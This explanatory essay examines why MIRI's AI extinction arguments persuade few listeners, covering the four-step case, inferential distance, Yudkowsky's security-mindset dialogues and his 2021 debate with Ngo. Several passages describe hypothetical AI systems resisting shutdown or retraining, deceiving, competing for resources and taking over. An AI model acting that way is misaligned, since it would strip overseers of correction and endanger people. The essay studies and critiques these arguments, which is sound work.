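# Why MIRI says its AI risk arguments are hard to convey

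## What MIRI argues and what it says fails to get across

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose leaders argue that advanced AI will by default kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's own account, the founders at first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky saw a problem in getting such an AI to share human values, and the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, including after it becomes much more capable. By 2020, MIRI's leaders doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time. Since 2023, they have put much of their effort into warning the public and governments.

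Many well-informed people have heard MIRI's warning and do not accept it, or accept it with far less confidence than MIRI does. Three of MIRI's writers have tried to explain why. MIRI's *Team* page in 2026 lists Yudkowsky, whose blog posts gave rise to the online forum LessWrong, as co-founder and board member. Nate Soares was executive director until 2023, when Malo Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president. Soares still held that post in late October 2026, when *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that he had given up on a pension because he thinks AI could cause human extinction within a decade. Rob Bensinger works in communications, and has written his own posts and helped edit those of the other two.

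MIRI now argues that all AI development should stop until someone has solved alignment. All three writers contributed to *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its case, which puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It became a bestseller, and a member of Congress held it up in the chamber in January 2026 (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026). MIRI's arguments are now well enough known that obscurity does little to explain why people disagree with them.

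### The case in four steps

MIRI's argument assumes that AI will go well past human ability. MIRI's writers see no reason for progress to stop at the human level, because computer hardware is far faster than neurons and developers can enlarge an AI by adding chips. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could master most intellectual fields about as well as people or better, to lead quickly to superintelligence, which would substantially surpass people at everything.

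1. **Ability and goals can vary independently.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named this the orthogonality thesis: with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis does not show that a brilliant AI will be indifferent to people, only that it could be. It removes the comforting thought that a clever enough system would work out for itself what is right. MIRI adds that an AI can pass its developers' ethics test without having human values.

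2. **Most goals favour survival and gaining resources.** Bostrom's name for this is instrumental convergence. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. So is anyone who wants to switch the AI off or retrain it to do something else, since either would leave the ball where it was. The AI needs no survival instinct to resist, only a goal and enough skill in pursuing it.

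3. **Training shapes behaviour without fixing what the system aims at.** Developers do not write goals into a modern AI. They adjust a neural network until its outputs score well, and many different inner aims could produce the same outputs. MIRI's usual comparison is with natural selection, which "trained" human beings to leave descendants and gave them, among other things, a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects AIs to acquire stand-ins of this sort, which match the intended goal during training and come apart from it later.

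4. **The first serious failure may leave no second try.** Engineers ordinarily build something, watch it fail and repair it. MIRI argues that an AI too weak to seize power cannot show what it would do if it were strong enough, much as nobody learns whether a candidate would abuse high office by watching them play a board game. Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), calls the decisive moment the "first critical try". He does not claim that alignment is impossible. Given a hundred years and unlimited retries, he thinks, people could solve every difficulty on his list.

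The conclusion depends on all of these claims. If training leaves an AI's aim unsettled, the aim will probably differ from what the developers wanted. If most aims favour control over resources, an AI with such an aim will compete with people for the resources they need to live. If the AI is strong enough to win, people won't be able to correct the mistake.

### Why a listener might stay unpersuaded

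Someone who has encountered this argument may still disagree because nobody has stated it to them in full, because it is weak, or because it is complete and strong but they have not absorbed it. MIRI's explanations are of the third kind. They describe a communication gap, in which disagreement persists after someone has stated an argument because the listener lacks something needed to weigh it. Critics tend to suspect that the argument is incomplete or weak.

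Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, suspect both in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They complain that when they try to answer people who fear their work, "there is no standard argument to respond to". They chose the 2025 book as the closest thing to one, but found that it used parables where they wanted premises, so they reconstructed the argument as best they could and disputed that. They point out that natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain, whereas training a neural network adjusts every parameter directly. They conclude that developers should get much closer to what they train for than evolution did. They also see no reason why there should be only one try. Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend a long time in a similar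 position, during which people can notice faults and fix them.

They also object that the theory makes no predictions about present systems that could count against it. One reader replied that some dangers would appear only in very capable AIs, so their absence today proves little. That reply is fair, but it also means that evidence from present systems cannot settle the matter.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who examined the older arguments closely, had earlier made a similar pair of complaints. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he found that these arguments often rest on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. He found some newer arguments plausible, but nobody had yet set them out at length. He also noticed that very few sceptical experts had written out, point by point, where they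 thought the mistakes were. Without detailed objections, it is hard to tell whether sceptics have found a flaw or missed the point.

Detailed objections to MIRI's arguments do not always look like failures to understand them. When *The Problem* appeared on LessWrong in August 2025, one commenter objected that it relied heavily on AI improving very fast and supported this claim with steps that did not follow. The commenter asked whether the conclusion would change if people had three years to work with nearly human-level AGI before anything plainly superintelligent arrived. They would have been less critical of a milder conclusion, that AI is extremely dangerous and human survival uncertain. The commenter had evidently grasped what the text said and could identify the inference they rejected. MIRI's writers can still answer that the objection reflects a missing skill or theory, and much of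 the later dispute is about whether that answer is justified.

In *The Problem*, MIRI gives a more ordinary explanation, listing four common errors: comparing AI to familiar things instead of thinking about it on its own terms, underestimating how AI could speed up AI research, underestimating exponential growth, and overrating human intelligence relative to what is possible. A writer can at least name these errors and hope readers correct for them.

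### Inferential distance

Yudkowsky's early account of why explanations fail was about science in general. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), he argued that speakers underestimate how many steps of reasoning lie between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion. He traced this habit to prehistory, when hunter-gatherers lived in bands of at most 200 people, had no writing, and so shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis was or why anyone would want water. Yudkowsky thought people still expect explanation to work like this, even when a scientific conclusion is a hundred steps from common knowledge.

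His main example is a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". This persuades a physicist, who has learned how often simple theories have succeeded in the history of science. Someone without that background hears an interesting remark with no obvious use for understanding office politics or mending a car. The biologist has gone back one step in the explanation but needed to go back at least two. Neither side sees the gap, so the biologist thinks the listener is an idiot and the listener thinks the biologist is arrogant.

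The essay gives no evidence for its story about hunter-gatherers, but its practical advice does not depend on that story. A clear argument has to start from what the audience already believes. For example, someone who hears that an AI would resist being switched off may imagine a machine that fears death, and find the idea silly. The argument needs to explain that being switched off gets in the way of nearly any goal, so an AI could resist it without feeling fear.

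In the 2007 account, the fault lies with the speaker, who can fix it, though laboriously, by going back further and supplying the missing steps. But the account uses an example in which the reader already knows that the biologist is right. A speaker with mistaken background beliefs would have the same experience of making a seemingly obvious point to someone who doesn't find it obvious. So although inferential distance can explain why a good argument fails to persuade, it can't show that an unpersuasive argument is good.

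### No main idea

Different listeners also need different steps supplied. In autumn 2021, Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment online with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, while Soares moderated. MIRI published the transcripts, which open with a note that Yudkowsky added on 6 November, after some early attempts to summarize the debate had gone wrong. He asked readers not to call any point his "MAIN idea" or say that he thought it was the key, and instead to write that he "replied that" or "tried the counterargument that" something was so.

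His reason was that everybody arrives with different sticking points, and that what he says changes drastically to match. Years before, people had balked at orthogonality, at instrumental convergence, or at the very possibility of superintelligence. By 2021 people close to Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, were getting stuck on other things. He added that a report of what he said is an observation, whereas a claim about his main idea is a guess about his state of mind, and often a wrong one. (He then warned readers, with some humour, against taking this distinction for his key idea.)

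He told Ngo that people who expect alignment to be manageable usually have a particular method in mind, so he looks for a step in it that is harder than they realise. The point he argues longest in a conversation therefore reflects the other person's doubts at least as much as his own reasons. A reader who already accepts that goals and ability are independent needs to hear about training. Barnett and his colleagues, who expect a long middle period, need an answer about the first critical try. Each could form a different impression of the core argument.

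"Core argument" is also ambiguous. It can mean the premises on which a conclusion depends, or the consideration that changes somebody's mind. Yudkowsky's request is about the second, and leaves open whether a fixed list of premises exists. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for an argument with premises and a conclusion, Bensinger replied in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) that people who expect disaster drew on many lines of evidence rather than a crisp deduction, and that the lines that weighed most vary from person to person and are hard to draw out. He suggested an older piece by Yudkowsky as a rough substitute, so that people could say which premises they wanted to examine.

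It is legitimate to build a case this way, and historians and doctors often argue from many partial indications. But it makes criticism harder, because a critic who refutes one line of evidence may find that the case rested mainly on the others. Proponents who lose a line of evidence should become somewhat less confident, but outsiders can rarely check whether they have. Building the case this way also gives some support to people who say that nobody has given them the full argument. If its form depends on the listener, most listeners will have heard only the part that answered their own doubts.

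MIRI's later explanations require more of the listener than the 2007 essay did. They include two fictional dialogues on computer security (MIRI 2017), Yudkowsky's remarks to Ngo, Soares's 2022 post on what he calls the "sharp left turn", and his 2023 post on "deep deceptiveness".

| Year | Explanation | What the listener lacks, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Yudkowsky, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* | Steps of reasoning that the speaker left out |
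| 2017 | Yudkowsky, dialogues on security mindset | The skill of distrusting the assumptions behind one's own belief that a system is safe |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky, in conversation with Ngo | A deep theory of intelligence, which shows what seemingly separate abilities have in common |
| 2022 | Soares, on the sharp left turn | Awareness that an AI's abilities may begin to work far outside its training while its alignment does not |
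| 2023 | Soares, on deep deceptiveness | Awareness that deception can arise from general thinking skills, none of them deceptive taken alone |

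## The missing skill in Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogues

In 2007, Yudkowsky attributed the communication gap to steps the speaker had left out. Ten years later, he used fiction about computer security to describe a gap that extra steps might not close. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a philanthropist called Amber asks a security professional called Coral why secure software is so hard to write. In a sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber returns for help with a company she has invested in. In these dialogues, Coral struggles to convey a skill to Amber.

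### Rare failures and deliberate searches

Amber begins by asking, reasonably, why security should be a separate subject when programmers already have to stop their programs from misbehaving. Coral asks her to imagine a program that takes in one kilobyte at a time, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designer never intended. That is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, but only one input in every 10²³⁰⁰. If the program had received a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang, it would have processed about 4 × 10²⁶, and the chance that even one caused the unintended behavior would be around 1 in 10²²⁷³.

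Ordinary use would never reveal the fault, but someone who understands the program may be able to work backwards to an input that breaks it, and one such input is enough. Amber takes this to mean that security is hard because the opponent may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral calls that almost right, but the search matters more to her, because anything that selects strongly for particular outcomes can drive a system into states its designer failed to imagine.

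### Hiding the key or hashing the password

The term "security mindset" comes from Bruce Schneier, a writer on security whom Coral quotes. He once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to fill in with an address so the company could post some live ants. It interested him that the company would send ants to anyone he named. He wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

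Yudkowsky divides this skill into two parts. The first, ordinary paranoia, is imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. The second, which is harder, is distrusting the assumptions behind one's own belief that a system is safe.

His main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read it, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the computer. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a login, so an attacker may find the key too, or trick the machine into using it. Seven hidden keys would hardly be better than two, because an attacker who has found two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. (One reader, niconiconi, pointed out that splitting a secret works well if separate people hold the pieces. Amber's trouble is that all her hiding places are on one machine.)

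Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the results. Someone who steals the file gets nothing the system will accept as a password, so safety no longer depends on the file staying secret. Coral has removed that assumption, whereas Amber added an obstacle to reaching the file. The thief can still try to guess weak passwords, and Coral would guard the file anyway as a second line of defence. The wiki entry *Security Mindset* describes the aim as a positive argument for safety that rests on few assumptions, each of them very certain. A designer could keep finding and patching holes without ever having such an argument.

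The two halves of the skill can be hard to tell apart. Coral describes companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered it and began receiving the replies, some containing bank details. Coral says an ordinary paranoid would ask how likely that was, whereas she would want a system that was safe either way. Alex Mennen, a reader, thought ordinary paranoia should have caught the problem. Stuart Armstrong replied that most things are obvious in retrospect, and that so many companies had missed it.

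### A scenario heard as a forecast

Coral then steps out of character to report a conversation Yudkowsky had about AGI. He was discussing how to stop a growing AI that made a breakthrough overnight from thinking too much while unattended. The other person thought it unlikely that an AGI would gain power so fast. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself at a set limit until a programmer has checked the progress. It should also use only the abilities an operator has approved, so that safety does not depend on the operator saying "no" in time.

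Amber still finds it unreasonable to worry about an AI that gains cosmic powers in a millisecond. Coral answers that if an AGI would hurt people once it had such powers, its builders have made something that is in some sense already trying to hurt them and lacks only the power to do so.

This exchange probably explains more about why MIRI's arguments are misunderstood than anything else in the dialogues. Coral means the scenario as a test of the design. If the system is safe only because the AI improves slowly, she wants a different system. Amber takes the scenario as a forecast and gives it a low probability. A listener who takes every such scenario as a prediction will hear a series of unlikely stories. Still, this part of the misunderstanding can be explained in a few sentences. It also doesn't account for all the disagreement, because MIRI does predict that extinction is likely, and a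 listener may fairly judge that claim as a forecast.

### What Coral's advice leaves out

Coral calls the skill "not entirely effable". She says the internet would look very different if a handful of maxims could teach it. She compares herself to a mathematician explaining why one route to a proof looks more promising than another. The listener can agree with the whole explanation without becoming a mathematician.

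Coral does try one exercise, near the end of *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. She asks Amber to write down the assumptions behind her belief that a system is secure, then ask herself whether she really believes them. Amber offers the assumption that the login system works to keep out attackers. Because this is a hope rather than the kind of neutral fact Coral wanted, Coral admits that her advice "has left out all the important parts anyone would need".

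After several more failures, Coral supplies the answer herself. She says that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as 50 coin tosses, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Fifty tosses have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible results, so a trillion guesses would find a given password less than once in a thousand attacks. Coral bases the trillion limit on one guess per second on each of fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections for less than a month, which comes to under 780 billion guesses. Amber can follow such steps but could not produce them herself, and Coral is "wildly guessing" when she says that practice might help.

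Yudkowsky says his real purpose is to do the same for AGI, by replacing the belief that an AGI won't want to kill anyone with factual claims about which neural networks a training process can reach. He admits that his own example claim still contains too much wishful language.

Ben Pace, another reader, thought the dialogue form helped teach the idea. Amber keeps restating it plausibly and Coral keeps telling her that she hasn't got it quite right, so a reader who agreed with Amber makes the same mistake and learns why it was wrong.

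### Mr Topaz

In the sequel, Coral, who had doubted that she could teach the skill, comes to doubt that she can persuade anyone who lacks it. Amber's company has raised $100 million to build drones that will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once a prototype works. When Amber worried that someone might fool the drones into giving out money, he said that of course nobody would program them to give money to just anyone. Coral concludes that he pictures only how the system might work, and lacks even ordinary paranoia. His gifts as an engineer don't reassure her, because she thinks the talent he lacks is separate from general intelligence and programming ability.

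Amber can't easily solve the problem by hiring someone either. Coral borrows a point from the investor Paul Graham that executives without taste in design cannot tell which designers have it, so they hire people who merely seem like good designers. Investors without security mindset would likewise choose an adviser who talks soberly about risk. Even a good adviser would have to win an argument over every costly precaution, so Coral thinks the person with the skill must be at least a co-founder. Amber suggests putting the advice more gently and starting with whatever is cheap. Coral replies that any message Topaz liked would leave his drones insecure. She agrees to meet him anyway, and to "use verbal persuasion to turn him into Bruce Schneier".

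A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* remarked that everything in it applies directly if one replaces the drone company with an AGI research lab. On this reading, the dialogue predicts that the heads of AI companies will not take MIRI's advice, however well MIRI explains it.

Amber pleads that raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal. Coral answers that effort tends to multiply the odds of success, and does not add percentage points. If the probability of success is p, the odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose that tactful advice makes them five times better:

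| Chance at the start | Odds of success at the start | Odds after a fivefold gain | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 200,000 | 0.0005% |
| 15% | 15 to 85 | 75 to 85 | about 47% |

Coral puts Topaz in the top row, so she sees little point in advising him. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the starting odds, which Yudkowsky made up for the story. John Maxwell, a reader who had recently taken a computer security class, asked in a comment on the second dialogue whether Coral could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. He thought someone with a real security mindset would doubt their own judgement more.

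### Whether people can learn it

Maxwell had already objected that Yudkowsky's first dialogue gave little evidence that people either have security mindset or lack it. Exam scores in Maxwell's class had a single peak, whereas a sharp divide might have produced two. Maxwell suspected that ordinary paranoia and the deeper kind differ only by degree, and that professionals see many examples of flaws and learn habits for finding them that other people could practise too.

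The exam scores are weak evidence. The class taught specific flaws and general principles, so its exam may have tested little of the skill Coral means, and a single class might not include anyone with a talent as rare as she describes. Coral's position is milder than Maxwell makes it sound. She says that talent benefits greatly from practice, and she doesn't mind whether Amber calls the difference one of kind or of degree. But she also warns that many people, possibly including Amber, will turn out to be unable to think this way.

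In a passage that Coral quotes, Schneier says that he has often wondered how much of the security mindset is innate, and that it is far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. Maxwell noticed that the quotation stops just before Schneier praises Tadayoshi Kohno, a professor who was trying to teach the mindset at the University of Washington. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, finds nothing magical about the class, and writes that anyone can exercise the mindset by looking at the world as an attacker would. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* gives students marks for posting their own observations in Schneier's manner. But looking for attacks is what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, which Coral agrees people can train. Such courses are much weaker evidence that people can learn the habit of removing assumptions.

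Researchers have been slow to define the skill. *The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a way of thinking that some security professionals have and believe to be especially useful in their work. This definition leaves open whether it is especially useful.

One commenter on the second dialogue described how a medical-equipment company learned to choose security advisers. It put one of its own development managers in charge of security. He hired consultants, took training courses and went to hackers' conferences, and after some years he could judge consultants' work and recruit real experts. If the story is accurate, an organisation without the skill acquired it, but this took years, money and a wish to learn, and Topaz doesn't wish to learn. The commenter added that security staff at another large company had learned in the same way, then left because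 they had too little influence.

Coral's main evidence that the talent is rare is the poor state of internet security, but people also leave software insecure for other reasons. A commenter who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy said that companies regard fraud as a small yearly cost and spend accordingly. Patrick McKenzie similarly says in Complex Systems' *Fraud levels are a policy choice* that "the optimal amount of fraud is greater than zero". Schneier says in *What Will It Take?* that even the most spectacular security failures don't affect 99.9% of the country, so few people make security a priority. Coral herself thinks it is sensible to fix bugs as they turn up if the software is offline, handles nothing valuable and cannot hurt anyone.

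She also criticizes websites for requiring capitals and punctuation in passwords instead of measuring entropy. To her, this shows that nobody competent advised the people in charge. Maxwell replied that the rule is easy to program and helps people who would otherwise choose "password". Measuring entropy is also harder than Coral implies, because entropy depends on how somebody chose the password. If a user submits "aaaaaaaaaa", the password alone doesn't show whether they held down a key or used a random generator that happened to produce it.

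Developers' skills seem patchy. Schneier's *Software Developers and Security* reports a survey in which 68% of security professionals thought that fewer than half of developers could spot security holes. Nearly 70% of developers said they got little guidance or help with writing secure code. Either a lack of talent or a lack of teaching could explain the professionals' answer.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders, who had talked to him about the second dialogue before he published it, agreed that he had given little evidence that the skill is often untrainable, but said Yudkowsky had meant to propose the idea without defending it in detail. Another defender described often trying to explain security to a smart person while "sensing the gap that seemed wider than a mere lack of knowledge". But the biologist in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay would have felt much the same, even though the listener there lacked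 only knowledge.

MIRI's history suggests that people can learn security mindset. Maxwell pointed out that Yudkowsky founded the institute to build AI without regard for safety. If the mindset is inborn, and anyone who has it would have seen the danger at once, then Yudkowsky does not have it. Maxwell meant this conclusion to be absurd, and the defender who had sensed a gap replied that people with the mindset still make mistakes. They do, but it is at least as likely that Yudkowsky acquired some of the skill later, in which case others could too.

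### A search without an attacker

Amber asks how Coral knows that she has the rare skill and isn't fooling herself. Coral offers no test, and talks instead about readers who underrate themselves. The lack of a test matters less in computer security, because attackers eventually show whose systems are secure. Nobody has yet been able to test a plan for aligning superintelligence in that way, and MIRI argues that failing the first real test may leave no chance to try again. If people without the skill cannot recognise it, they cannot tell whether Yudkowsky has it or only sounds as though he does. His explanation therefore gives them no reason to trust him over an equally confident opponent.

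The analogy also needs something in AI that acts like an attacker. Yudkowsky argues that optimisation plays this role. Training searches a vast range of possible networks, and a capable AI searches a vast range of plans, so either might find something the designers never imagined. But an attacker looks for bad inputs, whereas training selects networks that score well, so it will reliably produce dangerous networks only if something links high scores to danger. MIRI claims that the two are linked, because training doesn't determine an AI's aims and gaining resources helps with most aims. Someone who rejects those claims has a reason not to treat AI as an adversary, however good they are at security. People usually tolerate some insecurity because they can recover from the losses, as a bank can from fraud. If MIRI's claims are right, that reasoning fails for AI, because humanity could not recover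 from extinction.

Commenters also disagreed about whether designers could confine the danger. Coral insists that every part exposed to an attacker must be robust, as must everything that part interacts with. Maxwell's counter-example was Qubes, an operating system that keeps programs in isolated compartments, so that its security depends mainly on the small layer separating them. Another commenter replied that Qubes succeeded because its leaders were security experts who put security first, but named Apple's iOS as an exception, since it had become surprisingly secure at a company that tended to put the user interface ahead of security. A third argued that an AGI has no separate "friendly part", just as an operating system has no separate secure part. Qubes weakens that comparison, because its engineers found a small part that most of its security could depend on. Whether anyone can do the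 same for AI depends on how AI systems work, and MIRI's writers would need a theory of intelligence to answer that question.

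## The missing theory in Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo and Bensinger's posts

Yudkowsky said in the first session of his debate with Ngo, on 5 September 2021, that he has a theory of intelligence and has mostly failed to pass it on. Ngo had suggested that people might build an AI that understands the world much better than they do but is much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Such an AI could help with alignment before anyone built something more dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that people ask for an AI that does one thing and not another because they don't see what the two things have in common.

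Yudkowsky compared doing science and taking over the world to driving red cars and driving blue ones. A system trained to drive red cars well could also drive blue ones, because what it had learned about steering and braking would work for both. Its makers might teach it to refuse blue cars, but it would still have the ability. The comparison clarifies Yudkowsky's claim but doesn't show that he is right, since Ngo thought the abilities needed for science and for taking over the world differed much more than those needed for driving red and blue cars.

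Ngo therefore asked what they had in common. Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining that to anyone. He said he could just about explain quantum mechanics to some people, but other things "defeat my abilities as an explainer". Later in the session he said that listeners might need homework exercises to see one structure appearing in many places, and that he had not worked out what the exercises should be.

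### What science and conquest are said to share

He did outline the answer. He calls the shared structure "consequentialism", meaning a way of getting results, not the moral theory of that name. A consequentialist process considers possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, and picks those whose results score highest. A cat moves differently when the mouse is somewhere else, but still catches it. Mathematicians prove small theorems on the way to large ones. A scientist planning an experiment searches for a set-up whose outcome would distinguish between two hypotheses, and someone plotting to take over the world would search in the same way for a plan that would succeed.

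When the debate resumed on 8 September, Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky answered that the work is consequentialist no matter what does it. He asked Ngo to imagine a malfunctioning time machine, with no mind, that outputs whatever will lead to the most paperclips. If a design for tiny machines that kill the programmers would lead to the most paperclips, the time machine will output that design. It makes little difference whether a computer sends the design straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

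Ngo then described a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, but doubted that training would reliably produce one. Ngo also asked why training should produce a powerful general planner at all, when other systems might score just as well. Yudkowsky answered that hard problems contain many smaller ones, and that training is likely to find one pattern that solves them all before it finds a separate solution to each. This is a claim about how training behaves, which the time machine thought experiment can't establish, so someone could understand the experiment and still reject the claim.

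### The homework

Yudkowsky explained the need for exercises with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman. Students had learned that light reflected from "a medium with an index" is polarised, but did not realise that this applied to sunlight reflected from water. Yudkowsky thinks people learn about consequentialism in the same way, as a phrase attached to a few textbook cases. He also gave an example from arithmetic, in which one child sees from 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 that the order of addition never matters, while another has to see it with apples and then again with money. Human intelligence and evolution were not enough to make his own idea of optimisation clear, and he needed a third example, a time-travel story he was writing. He believes he has a particular talent here, and so has little sense of which exercises other people need.

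He nevertheless suggested two exercises. In one, the student tries to design an agent that lets people press its off switch but doesn't try to make them press it, and sees each design fail. The other is about expected utility, the rule of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total. A few dozen times, the student takes an agent whose choices seem to break this rule and works out how to extract money from it. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something they prefer. A trader can lead them from A to C, then to B, then back to A, leaving them with what they started with and three pence poorer.

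Yudkowsky expected even these to fail, because a student who sees the problem with expected utility will propose an agent that doesn't use it. He said that when he talks people out of one perpetual motion machine, they invent a more complicated one.

Some ideas plausibly need practice, which is why physics students do problem sets. But physics students can check their answers without trusting the teacher. Answers to the money exercise can be checked the same way, but the exercise only covers what consistent choices look like. It doesn't show whether training will produce an AI that makes them. The off-switch exercise shows that the designs people have tried don't work, which is weaker than showing that no design can work.

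Yudkowsky also had a reason to leave some things unsaid. In a later session with Ngo, he said that publishing his theory of how to build AGI would do harm if the theory is true, and that an argument based on it would be unsound if it is false. Withholding the theory may be responsible, but it leaves listeners without part of the argument, however much homework they do.

### An argument for people who haven't done it

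Since he couldn't convey the theory, Yudkowsky offered an argument that didn't require it. People who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other, and they can correct for this before they learn the details. He gave the example of a watch, whose minute hand and second hand share a battery and a timing mechanism. Someone who has never seen inside one might think the hands move for unconnected reasons.

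Yudkowsky had some evidence. In an earlier debate, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific fields. Yudkowsky had pointed out that people design cars although the brain has no "Car Design Cortex". OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was later simpler in design, and generalised more widely, than even Yudkowsky had argued. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 counted against Hanson, but thought it counted against Yudkowsky too, since it could do some reasoning while showing little sign of pursuing goals.

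Ngo also saw the opposite bias, in which people who don't know how various human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knows nothing about eyes and ears and would assume that any creature able to see could also hear. This concession seriously weakens his argument, because it means that ignorance can make abilities look either more separate or more connected than they are.

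Ngo had once been fairly convinced that AI would advance suddenly because humans had. Learning more about how humans overtook chimpanzees moved him away from Yudkowsky's view. He came to think that a sharp cultural shift was partly responsible, and that AI training would involve nothing similar. Yudkowsky answered that AI would have other advantages, such as the ability to run on more and more hardware. He may be right, but by then they were arguing about the details again.

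### Deep knowledge

The researcher Adam Shimi went back through Yudkowsky's older essays to find out what sort of theory he had in mind. Shimi called it "deep knowledge", meaning a causal model that explains many known facts from a few principles and rules out whole classes of plans. He contrasts it with knowing only that a trend has held so far.

One of Yudkowsky's old examples is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The trend depends on engineers who think at human speed, so a forecaster extending it far into the future has no reason to expect the same rate once much faster AIs are designing the chips. One can predict from this causal model that progress should speed up, but not what the new doubling time will be. Shimi makes the same point with a restaurant. Twenty good meals there are a reason to expect another, until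 the cook leaves. A diner who doesn't know what made the food good can't tell whether the cook mattered.

Deep knowledge is therefore more useful for ruling out what won't work than for predicting what will happen. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty gear, because any such machine would break the laws of thermodynamics. To be taken seriously, the inventor would have to explain how the machine gets around those laws, and adding another wheel wouldn't do that. Yudkowsky sees most alignment proposals as similar additions that don't address the underlying reason he expects them to fail.

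This describes well how the debate looks to him. But physicists trust thermodynamics because people have tested it for two centuries, and many false theories would also let their believers dismiss proposals at a glance. Shimi answers that real deep knowledge compresses, meaning that a simple principle lets someone rederive most of what they already knew without special adjustments. Shimi admits that checking this for Yudkowsky's theory would take a great deal of work. One reader thought that some of Yudkowsky's own arguments failed the test. The claim that a planner is one command away from being dangerous seemed to this reader like a loose analogy, less persuasive than an account of how the failure would happen.

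### Predictions

In another session, Ngo wanted a more familiar kind of evidence, and he and Yudkowsky spent most of an hour on whether expected utility theory had made successful predictions. Ngo thought it would be strange if people could use a theory to conclude so much about future AI but nothing about things they could already check. Yudkowsky pointed to the Apollo programme, in which brains that evolved on the savanna got people to the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking about predictions, and that any theory can be made to fit what has already happened.

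Yudkowsky's defence was that people usually already know from common sense what the theory predicts. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, and he thought no other theory of the mind specifically does, but the prediction impresses nobody because everybody already knew it. Expected utility similarly predicts that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone making money in one way, they will look for another. He said his fears about AI required only predictions as ordinary as these.

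Ngo worried that people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits facts they have already seen. Testing predictions is the most reliable protection against this that science has found. Yudkowsky said that there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that anyone who refused to draw conclusions from them would end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. He compared the situation to being lost in a forest, where a person has to guess which way is north without waiting for a tested theory of forests. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so it mattered that the theory implying they were lost had weaknesses.

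In the same exchange, Yudkowsky claimed less certainty than his perpetual motion comparison suggests. He said that if this were thermodynamics, he would announce that the machine was impossible and there would be no debate. Instead, he could say how things looked and stay alert for a "miracle", meaning a favourable development that his model didn't predict.

He also admitted to an earlier miss. He had argued at length that AI could become very powerful by improving itself, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without self-improvement. He maintained that his argument was right about its own subject but that something else happened first, and he accepted that he could be wrong in a similar way again. It would be unfair to call this a refutation, but it gives outsiders good reason for caution, because a theory of intelligence can be true and still explain little about the AI that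 companies build.

Another reader more bluntly summarized Yudkowsky's position as "Trust me", since he had done the homework, his listeners hadn't, and he couldn't tell them what it was. This reader added that science largely consists of publishing the homework so that others can find the mistakes in it. Shimi defended Yudkowsky's good faith but wanted to know which observation would count against the theory, so that people could try to refute it.

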